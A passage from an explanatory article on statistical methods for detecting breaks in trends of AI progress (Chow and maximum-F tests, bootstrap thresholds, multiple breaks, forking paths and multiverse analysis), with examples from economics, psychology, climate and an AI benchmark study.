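The choice still matters a lot for forecasts. A year after the last model, the curve is 2.3 times as high as the second line, and after two years it is 13 times as high. Comparing one line with two can't settle whether a curve or a break is right, so the comparison has to include curves, as Epoch AI's did when it compared eight shapes for its Capabilities Index. A quadratic in time is a natural first check because it has three coefficients, as many as a hinge with a fixed date and fewer than two free lines.

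Hansen warns more generally in his review that a significant instability test often means the model is misspecified, for instance by omitting an important variable. On that reading, rejecting a single line is a reason to look for a better model, and a model with a break is one option.

### When a date is really fixed in advance

The F threshold is valid only if the break date doesn't depend on the data. Hansen writes in his review that an analyst who takes the date from known events must be able to argue that the choice of events was exogenous, meaning that the behaviour of the series didn't influence it. His example of a date that fails this condition is 1974. The oil shock that year is documented and its date is undisputed, but economists associate it with a slowdown because output slowed afterwards. The choice of 1974 therefore depends on the data, and a standard Chow test at that date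 can't show whether the shock had an effect.

Dates set by institutions are easier to defend. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, mention research on whether the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate policy differed between chairmen, with the dates taken from their terms of office. Similarly, an analyst could test for a break in the training compute of Chinese models at October 2022, when the US restricted chip exports to China, provided the analyst chose that date before plotting those models.

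A test for a break is cleanest when someone writes down the date before the later data exist. The trial protocol *Implementation and Evaluation of a Wiki Involving Multiple Stakeholders Including Patients* does this for a wiki on best practices in trauma care, and commits to comparing levels and slopes before and after the wiki is introduced. The drawback is a lack of data. The protocol plans for ten quarterly measurements before the wiki and only four after it, although it cites a rule of thumb that ten are needed on each side even to detect a very large jump.

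Analysts who test for a break at "the release of reasoning models" have usually chosen that event after seeing the data, as with the oil shock. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became the obvious candidate largely because scores rose quickly after they appeared. If the trend had changed at some other time, analysts would probably have picked a different release to explain it. The event also has no single date. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and released the full version that December, and other developers followed over the next months. With few models in each quarter, moving the breakpoint between those dates can put influential points on different sides of it.

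Testing the date on a different series helps less than it seems to. An analyst might notice the bend in time horizons and then test the same date on the ECI, but many models appear in both, so a group of unusually strong models would raise both trends. Models released after someone proposed the date give a fairer test, though only of whether the faster pace continued.

Even with an exogenous date, a test can mislead about when the trend changed. Boldea and Hall caution that a significant result at a known date may reflect a change at a different one. If the true break came six months earlier, two lines split at the chosen date would still fit better than one, as they did with the smooth curve. For this reason, they write, researchers now commonly treat the date as unknown and use the data to locate it, which requires a stricter threshold.

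## Testing for a break when the data choose the date

When the date of a possible break is unknown, the usual approach is to run the Chow test at every plausible date and pick the date with the largest F statistic. This is a sensible way to estimate when a trend changed, but the ordinary F threshold is meant for one test at one date, so using it after a search produces false positives far too often.

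### Why the best date often looks significant

F varies from date to date even when the trend never changes, because each split groups the noise differently. At any one date, F exceeds the 5% threshold in 5% of series with no break. The largest F exceeds the threshold if F does so at any date tried. If an analyst tried ten dates and their F values were independent, the largest would exceed the threshold in 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of these series.

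The F values for different break dates are not independent. Moving the breakpoint past one model leaves all the other models in the same segments, so neighbouring dates give similar results. Trying 100 dates is therefore much less likely to produce a false positive than running 100 independent tests. But in a long series with no break, a search over the middle 70% of dates still finds an F value above the ordinary 5% threshold more than 40% of the time.

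In the invented twelve-model series, an outside event set the breakpoint at month 25.5, and the Chow test gave F = 11.9 with a p-value of 0.004. Suppose instead that the analyst had no such event and tried all seven dates that leave at least three models on each side. Six give an F between 0.5 and 3.2, and month 25.5 again gives 11.9. The chance that at least one of seven F values reaches 11.9 is at most seven times the chance for a single one, so the p-value is now at most 0.028. The break is still significant at the 5% level, but the evidence for it is weaker.

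A smaller F would not have remained significant after accounting for the search over dates. In this series, F = 5 has a p-value of 0.04 if the date is fixed in advance, but the upper limit for the p-value is 0.27 after a search over seven dates.

### The maximum-F test

Multiplying by the number of dates is too strict when there are many of them, because it ignores the similarity between neighbours. The maximum-F test (also called sup-F) uses the distribution of the largest F itself. The economist Richard Quandt proposed the statistic in 1960, and Donald Andrews published general thresholds for it in 1993. The test works as follows:

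1. Set aside a share of the points at each end, commonly 15%, and treat every remaining date as a candidate.
2. At each candidate date, fit separate lines before and after it and compute the Chow F.
3. Keep the largest F. Its date is the estimated breakpoint.
4. Compare this F with a threshold for the largest F.

Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives a corrected table of thresholds, which he found by simulating the test 100,000 times. The thresholds apply to F multiplied by the number of coefficients that may change, which is one if only the slope may change and two if both the level and the slope may.

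| Dates searched | 5% threshold, one coefficient | 5% threshold, two coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| One date fixed in advance | 3.84 | 5.99 |
| All but the first and last 25% | 7.87 | 10.78 |
| All but the first and last 15% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| All but the first and last 10% | 9.11 | 12.17 |
| All but the first and last 5% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

For two coefficients and the common 15% rule, F itself must reach 11.72 / 2 = 5.86, compared with 3.00 at a fixed date. The table also covers a search that trims 50% from each end, leaving only the midpoint. The thresholds for that search are 3.79 and 5.97, which match the ordinary ones apart from simulation error.

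The ordinary and the stricter thresholds come from the same formula. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, sets out the large-sample theory. If there is no break, and a date has a share λ of the points before it, then k·F at that date behaves like

‖W(λ) − λW(1)‖² / (λ(1 − λ))

where k is the number of coefficients that may change and W is a k-dimensional Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time. At any single λ, this expression has a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, whose 5% thresholds are 3.84 for k = 1 and 5.99 for k = 2. The maximum-F test needs the distribution of the highest point along the whole path. That has no simple formula, which is why Andrews simulated it.

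Trimming the ends is necessary because a line fitted to only a few points is very uncertain. The thresholds rise as the trimming shrinks because λ(1 − λ) is close to zero near either end, so a few points determine the formula's value and it fluctuates quickly. Without any trimming, the threshold would grow without limit as the series got longer.

Trimming prevents the test from placing a break in the excluded part of the series. In a three-year series of evenly spaced models, the 15% rule excludes roughly the last five months, which is often the period people are asking about. The 15% figure is a convention for analysts who have no idea where the break might be. Zivot notes that analysts can instead set the limits using information about the break's location, as long as that information doesn't come from the same data.

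### Thresholds for a series with a trend

Andrews's thresholds assume that the explanatory variables are stationary, meaning that their average and spread stay the same over time. Every log-linear fit violates this assumption because its explanatory variable is time. The first half of a series contributes about half of the sum of squares that determines a coefficient's precision when the variable is stationary, but only an eighth when the variable is time counted from the start, since the sum of t² grows with the cube of the length. This changes how the F values at different dates are related, and therefore the distribution of their maximum.

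*Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function* (Vogelsang, 1997) extended Andrews's theory to trending variables. *Testing for Multiple Structural Changes with Non-Homogeneous Regressors* (Kurozumi, 2014) computed thresholds for a straight-line trend whose level and slope may both change. With 5% trimming, the threshold is 13.70 at the 5% level, compared with 12.80 in Andrews's table, and 17.50 at the 1% level, compared with 16.57. Using Andrews's table for such a trend therefore causes some extra false alarms, though far fewer than using the ordinary threshold.

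Neither table fits AI data exactly. Both assume long series, and Kurozumi's trend rises by the same amount from each point to the next, whereas AI developers release models in clusters. The alternative is to simulate the null hypothesis for the actual release dates. Hansen (1998), in *Testing for Structural Change in Conditional Models*, introduced a method for this called the fixed regressor bootstrap, and proved that it remains valid when the explanatory variables include trends. Applied to a chart of AI models, it would work like this:

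1. Keep the release dates as they are.
2. Replace each model's value with random noise whose spread matches the size of that model's residual. The true trend can be left out, because adding the same line to every value doesn't change F.
3. Run the whole search on the artificial series and record the largest statistic.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest statistic is at least as large as the real one.

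The difference can be large even with decades of data. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tests a forecasting equation for US GDP with seven coefficients on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The maximum statistic is 27, with a p-value of 0.008 from Andrews's table and 0.106 from the bootstrap. Hansen concludes that the test rejects far too often in small samples when it uses the tabulated thresholds. Around 200 quarters count as small here because the equation has so many coefficients. The bootstrap, however, requires residuals that are uncorrelated over time.

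### The dispute over US output

Economists learned to account for the search for a break date during a dispute over how recessions affect output. A recession lowers output permanently if output follows a random walk with drift, but output eventually catches up if it fluctuates around a fixed trend. Standard tests in the 1980s could not reject the random walk for most US series. In 1989, Pierre Perron argued that a single break in the trend could mislead these tests, because a series that moves from one trend line to another looks as if a shock had been permanent. He allowed for a drop in level at the 1929 crash and a change in slope at the 1973 oil shock, and treated both dates as known. With these breaks included, he rejected the random walk for most of the series he examined.

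Lawrence Christiano objected in 1992 that people choose break dates after looking at the data, so conventional p-values overstate the evidence for a break. After accounting for this search, he found the evidence for a break in post-war US output too weak to reject a single trend. In the same year, Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews repeated Perron's analysis using the date in each series that gave the strongest evidence against a random walk. They derived stricter thresholds to account for this choice, and could still reject the random walk for some, but not all, of the series for which Perron had rejected it.

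Both papers showed that the same test statistic is weaker evidence when the date came from the data, but neither showed that the crash or the oil shock had no lasting effect. Later econometricians found a flaw in the new tests as well. Zivot and Andrews assumed that a random walk has no break, so their thresholds may be wrong if a series is a random walk with one. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, nevertheless counts tests that separate random walks from broken trends among three major innovations of the previous fifteen years, along with tests for a break at an unknown date and methods for estimating that date.

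The dispute is relevant to AI because part of the noise in AI series may also be a random walk. A random walk can drift away from any line for long stretches, and a search can easily mistake such a drift for a break. Doornik (2022), in *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility*, proposes running the maximum test on both the series and its step-to-step changes, then using the larger result. The step-to-step changes of a random walk are independent noise. In his simulations, the combined test kept the false-alarm rate fairly well controlled.

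### Davies's problem, AIC and BIC

The search needs special thresholds because a series without a break has no true break date. In the equation for two lines, the breakpoint c appears only in the terms for the jump and the change in slope. If both are zero, c drops out and every value of c gives the same line. The same problem affects other ways of choosing between models.

Standard test theory assumes that every estimated parameter approaches its true value as the data grow. An estimated break date can't do this when there is no break, because no true date exists. The estimate is then whichever date the noise makes look most like a break. Statisticians call this Davies's problem, after Robert Davies, who studied it in 1977 and 1987. His approach puts an upper limit on the p-value by adding a term to the p-value for a single date. The term grows with how much the test statistic moves up and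 down across the dates. Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended the results to linear models with unknown noise variance, which is the case for nearly any trend line.

AIC and BIC run into the same problem. These scores reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters, and the model with the lower score wins. For a least-squares fit with q parameters to n points,

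AIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2q

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + q · ln n

Going from one line to two free lines adds two coefficients and a break date. If the date counts as one ordinary parameter, the two-line model has the lower AIC when n · ln(RSS₁/RSS₂) exceeds 6, and the lower BIC when it exceeds 3 · ln n. Here RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums of squared residuals for the one-line and two-line models.

AIC often selects a model with a break when there is none, even though its penalty counts the date as a parameter. It selects the break when n · ln(RSS₁/RSS₂) at the best date exceeds 6. In a long series, this quantity has the same distribution as twice the maximum-F statistic. The cut-off of 6 is almost the same as the ordinary threshold of 5.99, which the search passes more than 40% of the time when there is no break. If the date behaved like an ordinary parameter, AIC would wrongly select the break in only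 about 11% of long series. An analyst who reports that "AIC favours the model with a break" may therefore have weak evidence.

BIC is stricter, but its cut-off rises with the number of points and reaches Andrews's 5% threshold of 11.72 only at about 50 models. METR's original time-horizon data has 17 state-of-the-art models, which gives a cut-off of 8.5. This is below Andrews's 10% threshold of 10.00, so BIC would prefer a break in more than 10% of cases where there is none. Above 50 models, BIC can miss modest breaks that the maximum-F test would detect.

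Short series make both scores less reliable. With twelve models, AIC's cut-off of 6 would produce a false break 13.5% of the time even at a single date fixed in advance. As with F, the remedy is to simulate series from the single line, run the full search on each, and count how often adding a break improves the score by at least as much as in the real data. The same caution applies to Epoch AI's search for a breakpoint in the ECI.

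### Finding the date of a hinge

Two free lines can be tested date by date, since only the split between models matters. A hinge, where the lines meet at the breakpoint, can lie anywhere between two release dates. The statistician Vito Muggeo published a fast way to find it in 2003, and his R package "segmented" has made it a common choice. The method starts from a guess and improves it:

1. Choose a starting date.
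2. Fit the hinge at that date, with an extra term that allows a jump there. This is the same as fitting two free lines.
3. Move the date to the point where the two lines cross.
4. Repeat until the date stops moving and the jump has shrunk to almost zero.

Suppose the guessed break date is month 20. The line after it rises two doublings a year faster than the line before, and at month 20 the later line is half a doubling higher. The lines then cross three months earlier, so the next guess is month 17. In Muggeo's formula, the new date equals the old one plus γ/β, where β is the change in slope and γ is the gap between the lines at the old date, with its sign reversed.

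The method can find hinges but not jumps. In the invented twelve-model series, the two free lines for a break at month 25.5 are parallel and two doublings apart. Because they never cross, β is zero and the formula has no answer. If it starts from another date, the method may settle on a hinge and make the jump look like a change in pace.

Even when a hinge exists, the procedure may stop at a date that fits better than its neighbours but worse than some distant date, so different starting guesses can give different answers. The procedure also assumes that a break exists and will often return a date even on pure noise, so it needs a separate test for whether there is a break. The usual t-test for the change in slope isn't valid here because it treats the date as known. The package therefore includes a test based on Davies's upper bound.

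### More than one break

A series may have more than one break, and the number of possible combinations of dates grows quickly with each added break. With 100 models, there are over 150,000 ways to place three breaks. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a procedure that estimates both the number of breaks and their dates from the data. Their later algorithm finds the best dates without fitting every combination. A hundred models contain only 5,050 stretches of consecutive models, so the algorithm fits a line to each stretch once, stores the sum of squared residuals, and uses the stored values to find the arrangement with the smallest total.

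To decide how many breaks there are, the procedure first tests no break against one. If the test rejects, it looks for another break within the existing segments, with a stricter threshold because it now searches several segments. It stops when no additional break is significant. In Kurozumi's table for a trend with 5% trimming, the 5% significance thresholds for testing no break against one, two and three breaks are 13.70, 24.78 and 33.62.

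In Kurozumi's simulations, how well the tests worked depended strongly on the number of breaks the analyst assumed. When that number is unknown, he recommends tests that need only an upper limit on it, such as five.

Trends create two further difficulties. The theory in Bai and Perron's 1998 paper rules out trending variables, so its published thresholds don't apply to a log-linear fit. The fast algorithm also fails when the trend has several hinges, as Doornik explains, because each segment must begin where the previous one ended, so the segments can't be fitted separately. Doornik's alternative removes one breakpoint at a time and looks for a better replacement, but it may miss the best overall arrangement.

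He also simulated series with two breaks and then searched for only one. When only the level jumped, the search tended to find one of the two true dates, more reliably in longer series. When the slope changed, it could pick a wrong date no matter how long the series was. An estimated break in an AI trend might therefore fall between two real changes.

### How precisely the data can date a break

Plotting the sum of squared residuals for every candidate date shows how clearly the data identify the break. In the twelve-model series, the sum is 1.18 at month 25.5 and at least 2.6 at every other candidate. A sharp dip like this points to one date. If the curve is nearly flat, many dates fit almost equally well, which could mean that the break is weak or absent, or that the trend is curved.

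In 1997, Bai derived a confidence interval for the break date. For a simple jump of size δ in a series with noise of standard deviation σ, the 95% interval extends 11 · σ²/δ² observations on either side of the estimate. That is about three observations if the jump is twice σ and eleven if the jump equals σ. The length of the series doesn't appear in the formula, because only points near the break help to date it. Many AI series have fewer than twenty points, so eleven observations on each side would cover most or all of the chart.

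Bai's intervals are too narrow when the break is small or moderate. In 2007, Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller proposed testing each date separately and keeping every date the test doesn't reject. Hansen compares the two methods on US GDP in a lecture. The best-fitting date for a break in the forecasting equation is the fourth quarter of 1980. Bai's 90% interval runs from 1979 to 1982, and Elliott and Müller's runs from 1981 to 2011. The second interval covers most of the data after 1980 but narrowly excludes the best-fitting date. Hansen considers it unclear whether Elliott and Müller's intervals are too wide, and recommends reporting both kinds.

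An uncertain date also makes the slope after the break uncertain. Analysts can treat the date as known only when the break is large enough to make it nearly certain. In one case that econometricians worked out, an interval for a coefficient after the break would have to extend about 4.9 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of the usual 1.96, to keep its 95% coverage for breaks of every size. This matters for most claims about AI progress, because people usually care more about the new doubling time than the date.

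### A search in AI data

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study of how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments, ran the full procedure. In each of its eight tasks, the model under test decides which experiments to run and a fixed coding agent carries them out, with a budget of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time a human expert needs to reach a score divided by the time the model needs to reach the same score. For example, a model that needs 20 hours where the expert needs 40 has a multiplier of 2.

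Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models and fitted the trend to the 17 that were at the frontier when released, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. They ran a Chow test at every release date that left at least three models on each side. To get a p-value, they resampled the residuals from a single trend line to make 3,000 artificial series without a break, and ran the same search on each. The largest F was 26.5, at the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and the p-value was below 0.001. Only six of the 17 models came out before that date. The estimated doubling time was 14.0 months before the break and 3.0 months after it.

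Searching for the break date also made the estimate of the new doubling time less precise. Jaffe and Sherburn computed 95% intervals from 1,000 resamples of the tasks and of the runs within each task. The interval was 2.3 to 4.8 months when they held the break at 11 December 2025, and 1.7 to 5.0 months when they chose the date again in every resample. In doublings per year, the second interval is about 70% wider. Most of the difference is at the fast end, probably because some resamples put the break later, which leaves a shorter and noisier stretch for estimating the slope. The search picked 11 December in 48% of resamples and the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%.

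The same data show why simulating the null matters. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored each model on its final result, regardless of how much computing time it used. The largest F for this measure was 7.2, on the same date. That F would have a p-value of about 0.008 if the date had been fixed in advance, and it exceeds Andrews's large-sample threshold of 5.86. The simulated series gave a p-value of 0.12, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single line with a doubling time of 14.6 months. A modest break is still possible, since 17 models may be too few to detect one.

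The median doubling time after the break stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months across variations of the analysis, such as dropping models or changing the reference runs used for comparison. With the two newest models left out, the search still found a significant break in 82% of resamples, the lowest share for any variation.

The scan compares one straight line with two, so it doesn't test whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually. The residuals from the single line were positive at both ends and negative in the middle, which a smooth upward curve would also produce. One variation replaced the two free lines with a hinge, but a hinge still assumes a sudden change in pace. Comparing these models with a quadratic or another smooth curve would test that assumption.

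The intervals also treat the list of models as fixed, because the resampling varies the tasks and runs but not the models. If the 17 models include an unusually strong group from late 2025 onwards, so does every resample. The p-value accounts for the search over dates but not for the choice of measure. The two measures come from the same runs, and only one has a significant break.

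## How choices made after seeing the data produce false breaks

The maximum-F test can correct for a search over dates because the analyst can list every date searched. There is usually no such list for the other choices behind a claim about AI progress. Jaffe and Sherburn reported both of their measures. If they had looked at the two charts and tested only the one that seemed more bent, readers would have seen a single p-value and no mention of the second measure.

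### Why one test can still mislead

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write a test result as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for the choices that define the analysis, such as which observations to drop. They distinguish four procedures:

- The researcher has only one possible test and runs it, which gives T(y).
- The researcher picks one of several possible tests and registers the choice before seeing the data, which gives T(y; φ).
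- The researcher looks at the data, picks the analysis that seems to suit them and runs it once. Other data would have led to another analysis, so the choices depend on the data, and the result is T(y; φ(y)).
- The researcher runs many tests and reports the best one.

Researchers who look at their data and then run one test often defend the result by saying they didn't run many. Gelman and Loken accept this but argue that the p-value is still wrong. A p-value depends on what would happen in hypothetical data sets with no real effect, so calculating it requires knowing how the researcher would have analyzed each one.

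Suppose two measures of AI progress have independent noise, and neither trend has changed. An analyst looks at both charts and runs a Chow test at the 5% level on the one that looks more bent. If that is always the measure with the larger F statistic, this is the same as testing both and reporting the more significant result. The false-alarm rate is then 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, nearly twice the stated 5%, even though the analyst ran only one test.

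Disclosing every analysis is therefore not enough. In its 2016 statement on p-values, the American Statistical Association asks researchers to report how many analyses they ran and which ones. Gelman (2016) agrees in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, but adds that readers also need to know which analyses the researchers would have run if the data had been different.

Gelman and Loken argue that a study can fairly be criticised for tests nobody ran. A p-value depends by definition on data that could have occurred but didn't, so anyone who reports one has already accepted this kind of reasoning. They also find it implausible when researchers insist that they would have done the same analysis on any data. Researchers who had such a plan beforehand could have registered it. Teams working on the same topic often choose differently. Two studies of how the menstrual cycle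 affects behaviour, published in the same journal in the same year, counted different days as fertile and compared them with different days. AI researchers differ in similar ways. Epoch AI's top-ten rule for frontier models and METR's record rule are both reasonable, so either organisation could have chosen the other's.

### How this differs from p-hacking

P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) did this on purpose in *False-Positive Psychology* to show how easy it is. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and found that those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by birth date (p = 0.04). To get this result, they left out a third song, checked the results after every ten or so participants, and picked the father's age from a long list of possible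 control variables. Without that control, the p-value was 0.33.

Simmons and colleagues also simulated experiments with no real effect. Allowing one kind of freedom, such as a choice between two outcome measures or the option of collecting more data, raised the false-positive rate from 5% to between 7.7% and 12.6%. Allowing four kinds together raised it to 60.7%. They attribute such false positives to ambiguity about the right analysis combined with the wish to find an effect, not to bad intentions.

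Gelman and Loken regret using the word "fishing" for such work, since it suggests a conscious search. Researchers who know they didn't search may conclude the problem doesn't affect them. It also needs a different remedy from p-hacking, because an honest list of all the tests would expose p-hacking but would show nothing unusual about the analyst who looked at two charts and tested one.

### The forks in a trend-break claim

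Anyone who tests an AI series for a break has to make at least eight choices, most of them with several defensible answers.

| Choice | Reasonable options | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | The earliest model, the start of a new era, the first reliable measurement | An unusually high first point flattens the early slope, so later growth looks faster |
| End date | Today, the last full year, the last fully tested model | Stopping just after a strong release puts a high point where it has most leverage |
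| Metric and scale | Compute, ECI, time horizon or one benchmark, on a linear or logarithmic axis | A series can be straight on one scale and bent on another |
| Models included | All, notable, record-setting, public only | A change in the list can look like a change in pace |
| Outliers | Keep them, drop them by eye, drop them by a numerical rule | One model near the end can create or remove a bend |
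| Curve | Straight line, quadratic, hyperbola | A smooth curve can pass for a break |
| Jump | Two free lines or a hinge | A hinge can turn a jump into a change in slope, or miss it |
| Number of breaks | None, one, several | A single break fitted to a series with two can fall between them |

With only two options for each choice, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible analyses. Some combinations make no sense, but many remain.

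The choice of scale can produce a bend even in data without noise. Suppose the log odds of success on a benchmark rise by exactly one with each new model, from −4 for the first to 4 for the ninth. In percentages, the scores are 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98. The gain per model grows from 3 points to 23 over the first half and then shrinks back to 3. An analyst could therefore report an acceleration using only the first five models, or a slowdown using only the last five.

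Automatic rules don't remove the problem. Rubin (2017), who examined Gelman and Loken's argument, gives the example of a researcher who drops a questionnaire item if it lowers the reliability of the scale in that sample. The rule is fixed, but the items it removes depend on the sample. Similarly, a rule that excludes AI models far above the trend line removes different models depending on the noise.

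### Forks that hide a real break

Dropping outliers can also remove the evidence for a real break, because the first models after the break lie far from the old line. In the invented twelve-model series, the ninth model was the first after the break. It lay outside the prediction interval computed from the first eight, so an analyst could have dropped it as an outlier.

Other choices can hide the break completely. Suppose that the fourfold jump in that series is real and that an outside event fixes its date at month 25.5, so there is no search to correct for. The analyst still has to decide whether to allow a jump and whether to include the first year, which contains four models. The four combinations give these p-values:

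| Models included | Two free lines | Hinge |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 0.004 | 0.17 |
| Without the first year | 0.09 | 0.95 |

The analyst could make each choice sound cautious by saying that the early measurements were unreliable or that a hinge has fewer parameters. Someone who expected steady progress could report the p-value of 0.95 without having tried anything else. That result doesn't show that the trend was steady, because the hinge can't represent a jump and eight models are a weak basis for any test.

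People have incentives to find either a speedup or a stall in AI progress. Someone who believes progress is speeding up and someone who believes it has stalled can each choose a defensible analysis and get the answer they expected.

### The arithmetic of many looks

If an analyst runs k independent tests at the 5% level on data with no break, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^k. This chance passes 50% at 14 tests and reaches 64% at 20. On average, one of those 20 tests will be significant.

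Tests that share most of their data tend to give false alarms on the same series, as tests at neighbouring break dates do, so each extra test raises the overall chance of a false alarm by less than an independent test would. The table shows this effect for 20 tests, assuming normally distributed test statistics with the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation between tests | Chance of at least one false alarm | Equivalent number of independent tests |
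|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 16% | 3 |
| 1 | 5% | 1 |

Simmons and colleagues found the same effect in their simulations. A researcher who tested two measures with a correlation of 0.5, and also their average, got a false positive in 9.5% of samples. Three independent tests would have produced at least one in 14.3% of samples.

Removing one of 17 AI models from a dataset usually leaves the test result highly correlated with the original. Switching from compute to time horizons gives a more independent result, so it raises the chance of a false alarm more. Overlap also weakens robustness checks, because surviving 20 variations that share nearly all their data is much weaker evidence for a break than 20 separate confirmations.

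The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests the threshold is 0.25%, so the break in the twelve-model series, with its p-value of 0.4%, would not be significant. This would be true even if the tests were so highly correlated that they needed a much milder correction. Simmons and colleagues reject such corrections because nobody knows exactly how many choices contributed to a finding, so deciding how much to correct gives the researcher another choice.

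### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers can keep the data from influencing their choices by registering the whole analysis before the data exist. For a trend break, the plan should specify the start date, the metric and its scale, the rules for including models and handling outliers, the curves to compare and the threshold. It should also set a date for the test, because testing repeatedly produces more false positives. In Simmons and colleagues' simulations, a researcher who started with 10 observations per group and tested again after each new one, up to 50, found a significant effect 22% of the time when none existed. An analyst who reruns a break test after every model release has a similar problem.

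In *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), the American Scientist version of their paper, Gelman and Loken doubt that registration can be a general solution. They often work with public data on elections or the economy that many people have already analysed, and they consider it close to meaningless to register a plan for data they know so well. AI charts have the same problem, because anyone who now writes a plan for analysing METR's existing time horizons has probably already seen the data.

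A registered plan is also only one of many possible analyses. If someone registers a hinge model, which allows the slope to change but not the level to jump, and the series turns out to jump, the p-value will be valid but the test will be poorly suited to the data.

### Running every reasonable analysis

In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues propose running all reasonable analyses and showing all the results. They tried this on one of the menstrual-cycle studies, which had surveyed 275 women and reported that fertility lowered religiosity in single women and raised it in women in relationships (p = 0.012).

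Steegen and colleagues listed five choices in preparing the data: how to define the fertile days (5 options), how to estimate the start of the next cycle (2), whom to count as single (3), and two rules for excluding participants (3 and 2). These make 180 combinations, of which 60 contradicted themselves. The effect was significant in only seven of the remaining 120 data sets, or 6%, which is about the share to expect on average if there were no effect.

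A second study, with 502 women, was less clear. For religiosity, the effect was significant in 88 of 210 data sets. Much of the difference came from women who had chosen the answer "dating or involved with only one partner", whom a researcher could count as either single or in a relationship. Identifying this ambiguity is arguably more useful than the percentage, because future studies can word the question better. For an AI trend, the same exercise might show that a break depends entirely on two models whose compute is uncertain, and researchers could then investigate those models.

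Steegen and colleagues acknowledge that the list of reasonable analyses is subjective. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask when options are arbitrary and when one is better justified than the others. In the twelve-model series, hinges would make up half of a multiverse with hinges and free lines. Hinges can't represent the jump, so their large p-values would be little evidence about whether it happened. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) warns that researchers can selectively add or omit analyses, and suggests asking a larger group to propose them.

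A multiverse analysis does not itself test whether its results as a whole could be due to chance. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) add such a test in *Specification curve analysis*. They list the reasonable specifications, plot the results to see which choices matter, and then test all the specifications jointly. They applied the method to three findings from two papers, one on discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and one on whether hurricanes with female names have different effects. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

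### Simulating the whole procedure

Analysts can also run a joint test for trend breaks by extending the simulation that Jaffe and Sherburn used for break dates to the other forks. The analyst lists the options for every choice, including any rule that would have used the data to choose between them, and then runs every combination, including every break date, on each artificial series. The joint p-value is the share of artificial series whose smallest p-value is at least as low as the smallest from the real data.

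The correlations between the tests also occur in the simulations, so they need no separate correction. But if the forks include several metrics, the simulation has to reproduce how those metrics are correlated across models.

The analyst also has to list the options. Some come to mind only after an odd pattern appears in the data, and the analyst can't simulate a choice they haven't thought of. The result therefore covers only the listed forks, and an incomplete list gives a p-value that is too small.

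Running the same procedure on artificial series that contain a break shows how often the analysis would find it. Without that check, a non-significant result could mean either that the trend was steady or that the data were too sparse to show a break.

### Testing on later data

The cleanest check is to apply an unchanged analysis to new data. Gelman and Loken describe how the psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large, significant relationship between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the experiment with a large new sample and a fixed analysis. The repeat would have had a 99% chance of reaching significance if the first estimate had been right, but its p-value was 0.59.

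AI analysts have to wait for new models to get more data, whereas psychologists can recruit more participants. In the hypothetical field with ten releases a year, a scatter of half an OOM and a slope of 0.6 OOMs per year, someone might claim that the slope has doubled to 1.2. After 18 months of new models, the standard error of the new slope would be about 0.3 OOMs per year. If the slope had really doubled, the new estimate would on average be two standard errors above the old slope, so the odds of a significant result would be only about even. By then, people may already have made the decisions that depended on the answer.

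### Exploratory results labelled as exploratory

Some researchers accept that they would have analyzed different data differently, but see nothing wrong with that because they think a paper should report what they found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy. They write that their own most important hypotheses came from looking at data, and that demands for statistical purity shouldn't hold research back. One of Gelman's projects compared rich and poor voters in rich and poor US states. Its patterns emerged only after many looks at the data, and later analyses of other elections confirmed them.

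The p-value loses its meaning when an analyst chooses a break after seeing the data. An analyst who noticed a bend and then fitted two lines can still report both slopes, show the chart and explain why a break is plausible, but can't claim that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Simmons and colleagues similarly think that everyone should do exploratory research, provided that they report it as exploratory or follow it with an exact replication.

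Without the p-value, readers have to weigh the evidence against what was plausible beforehand. A modest speed-up after a known rise in spending on computing needs less evidence from the chart than a sudden fivefold one with no known cause. Gelman and Loken argue that forking paths do the most damage when effects are small, samples are small and measurements are poor, and much less when a real difference is large. A break that puts every later model at ten times the old trend would appear with almost any choice of start date.

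### The disputed pause in global warming

Climate scientists have already argued about start dates. In the early 2010s, many people claimed that global warming had paused or slowed, usually starting in 1998 or 2001. Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell (*Change points of global temperature*, 2015) count close to 50 papers on the supposed pause, but note that few researchers had asked whether the trend had detectably changed.

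Both start years were unusually warm, which lowers any trend that begins there. For example, if the first year of a 17-year series lies 0.2 °C above the true line, that year alone lowers the fitted trend by about 0.04 °C per decade, a quarter of the long-term trend of 0.16 °C per decade since 1970.

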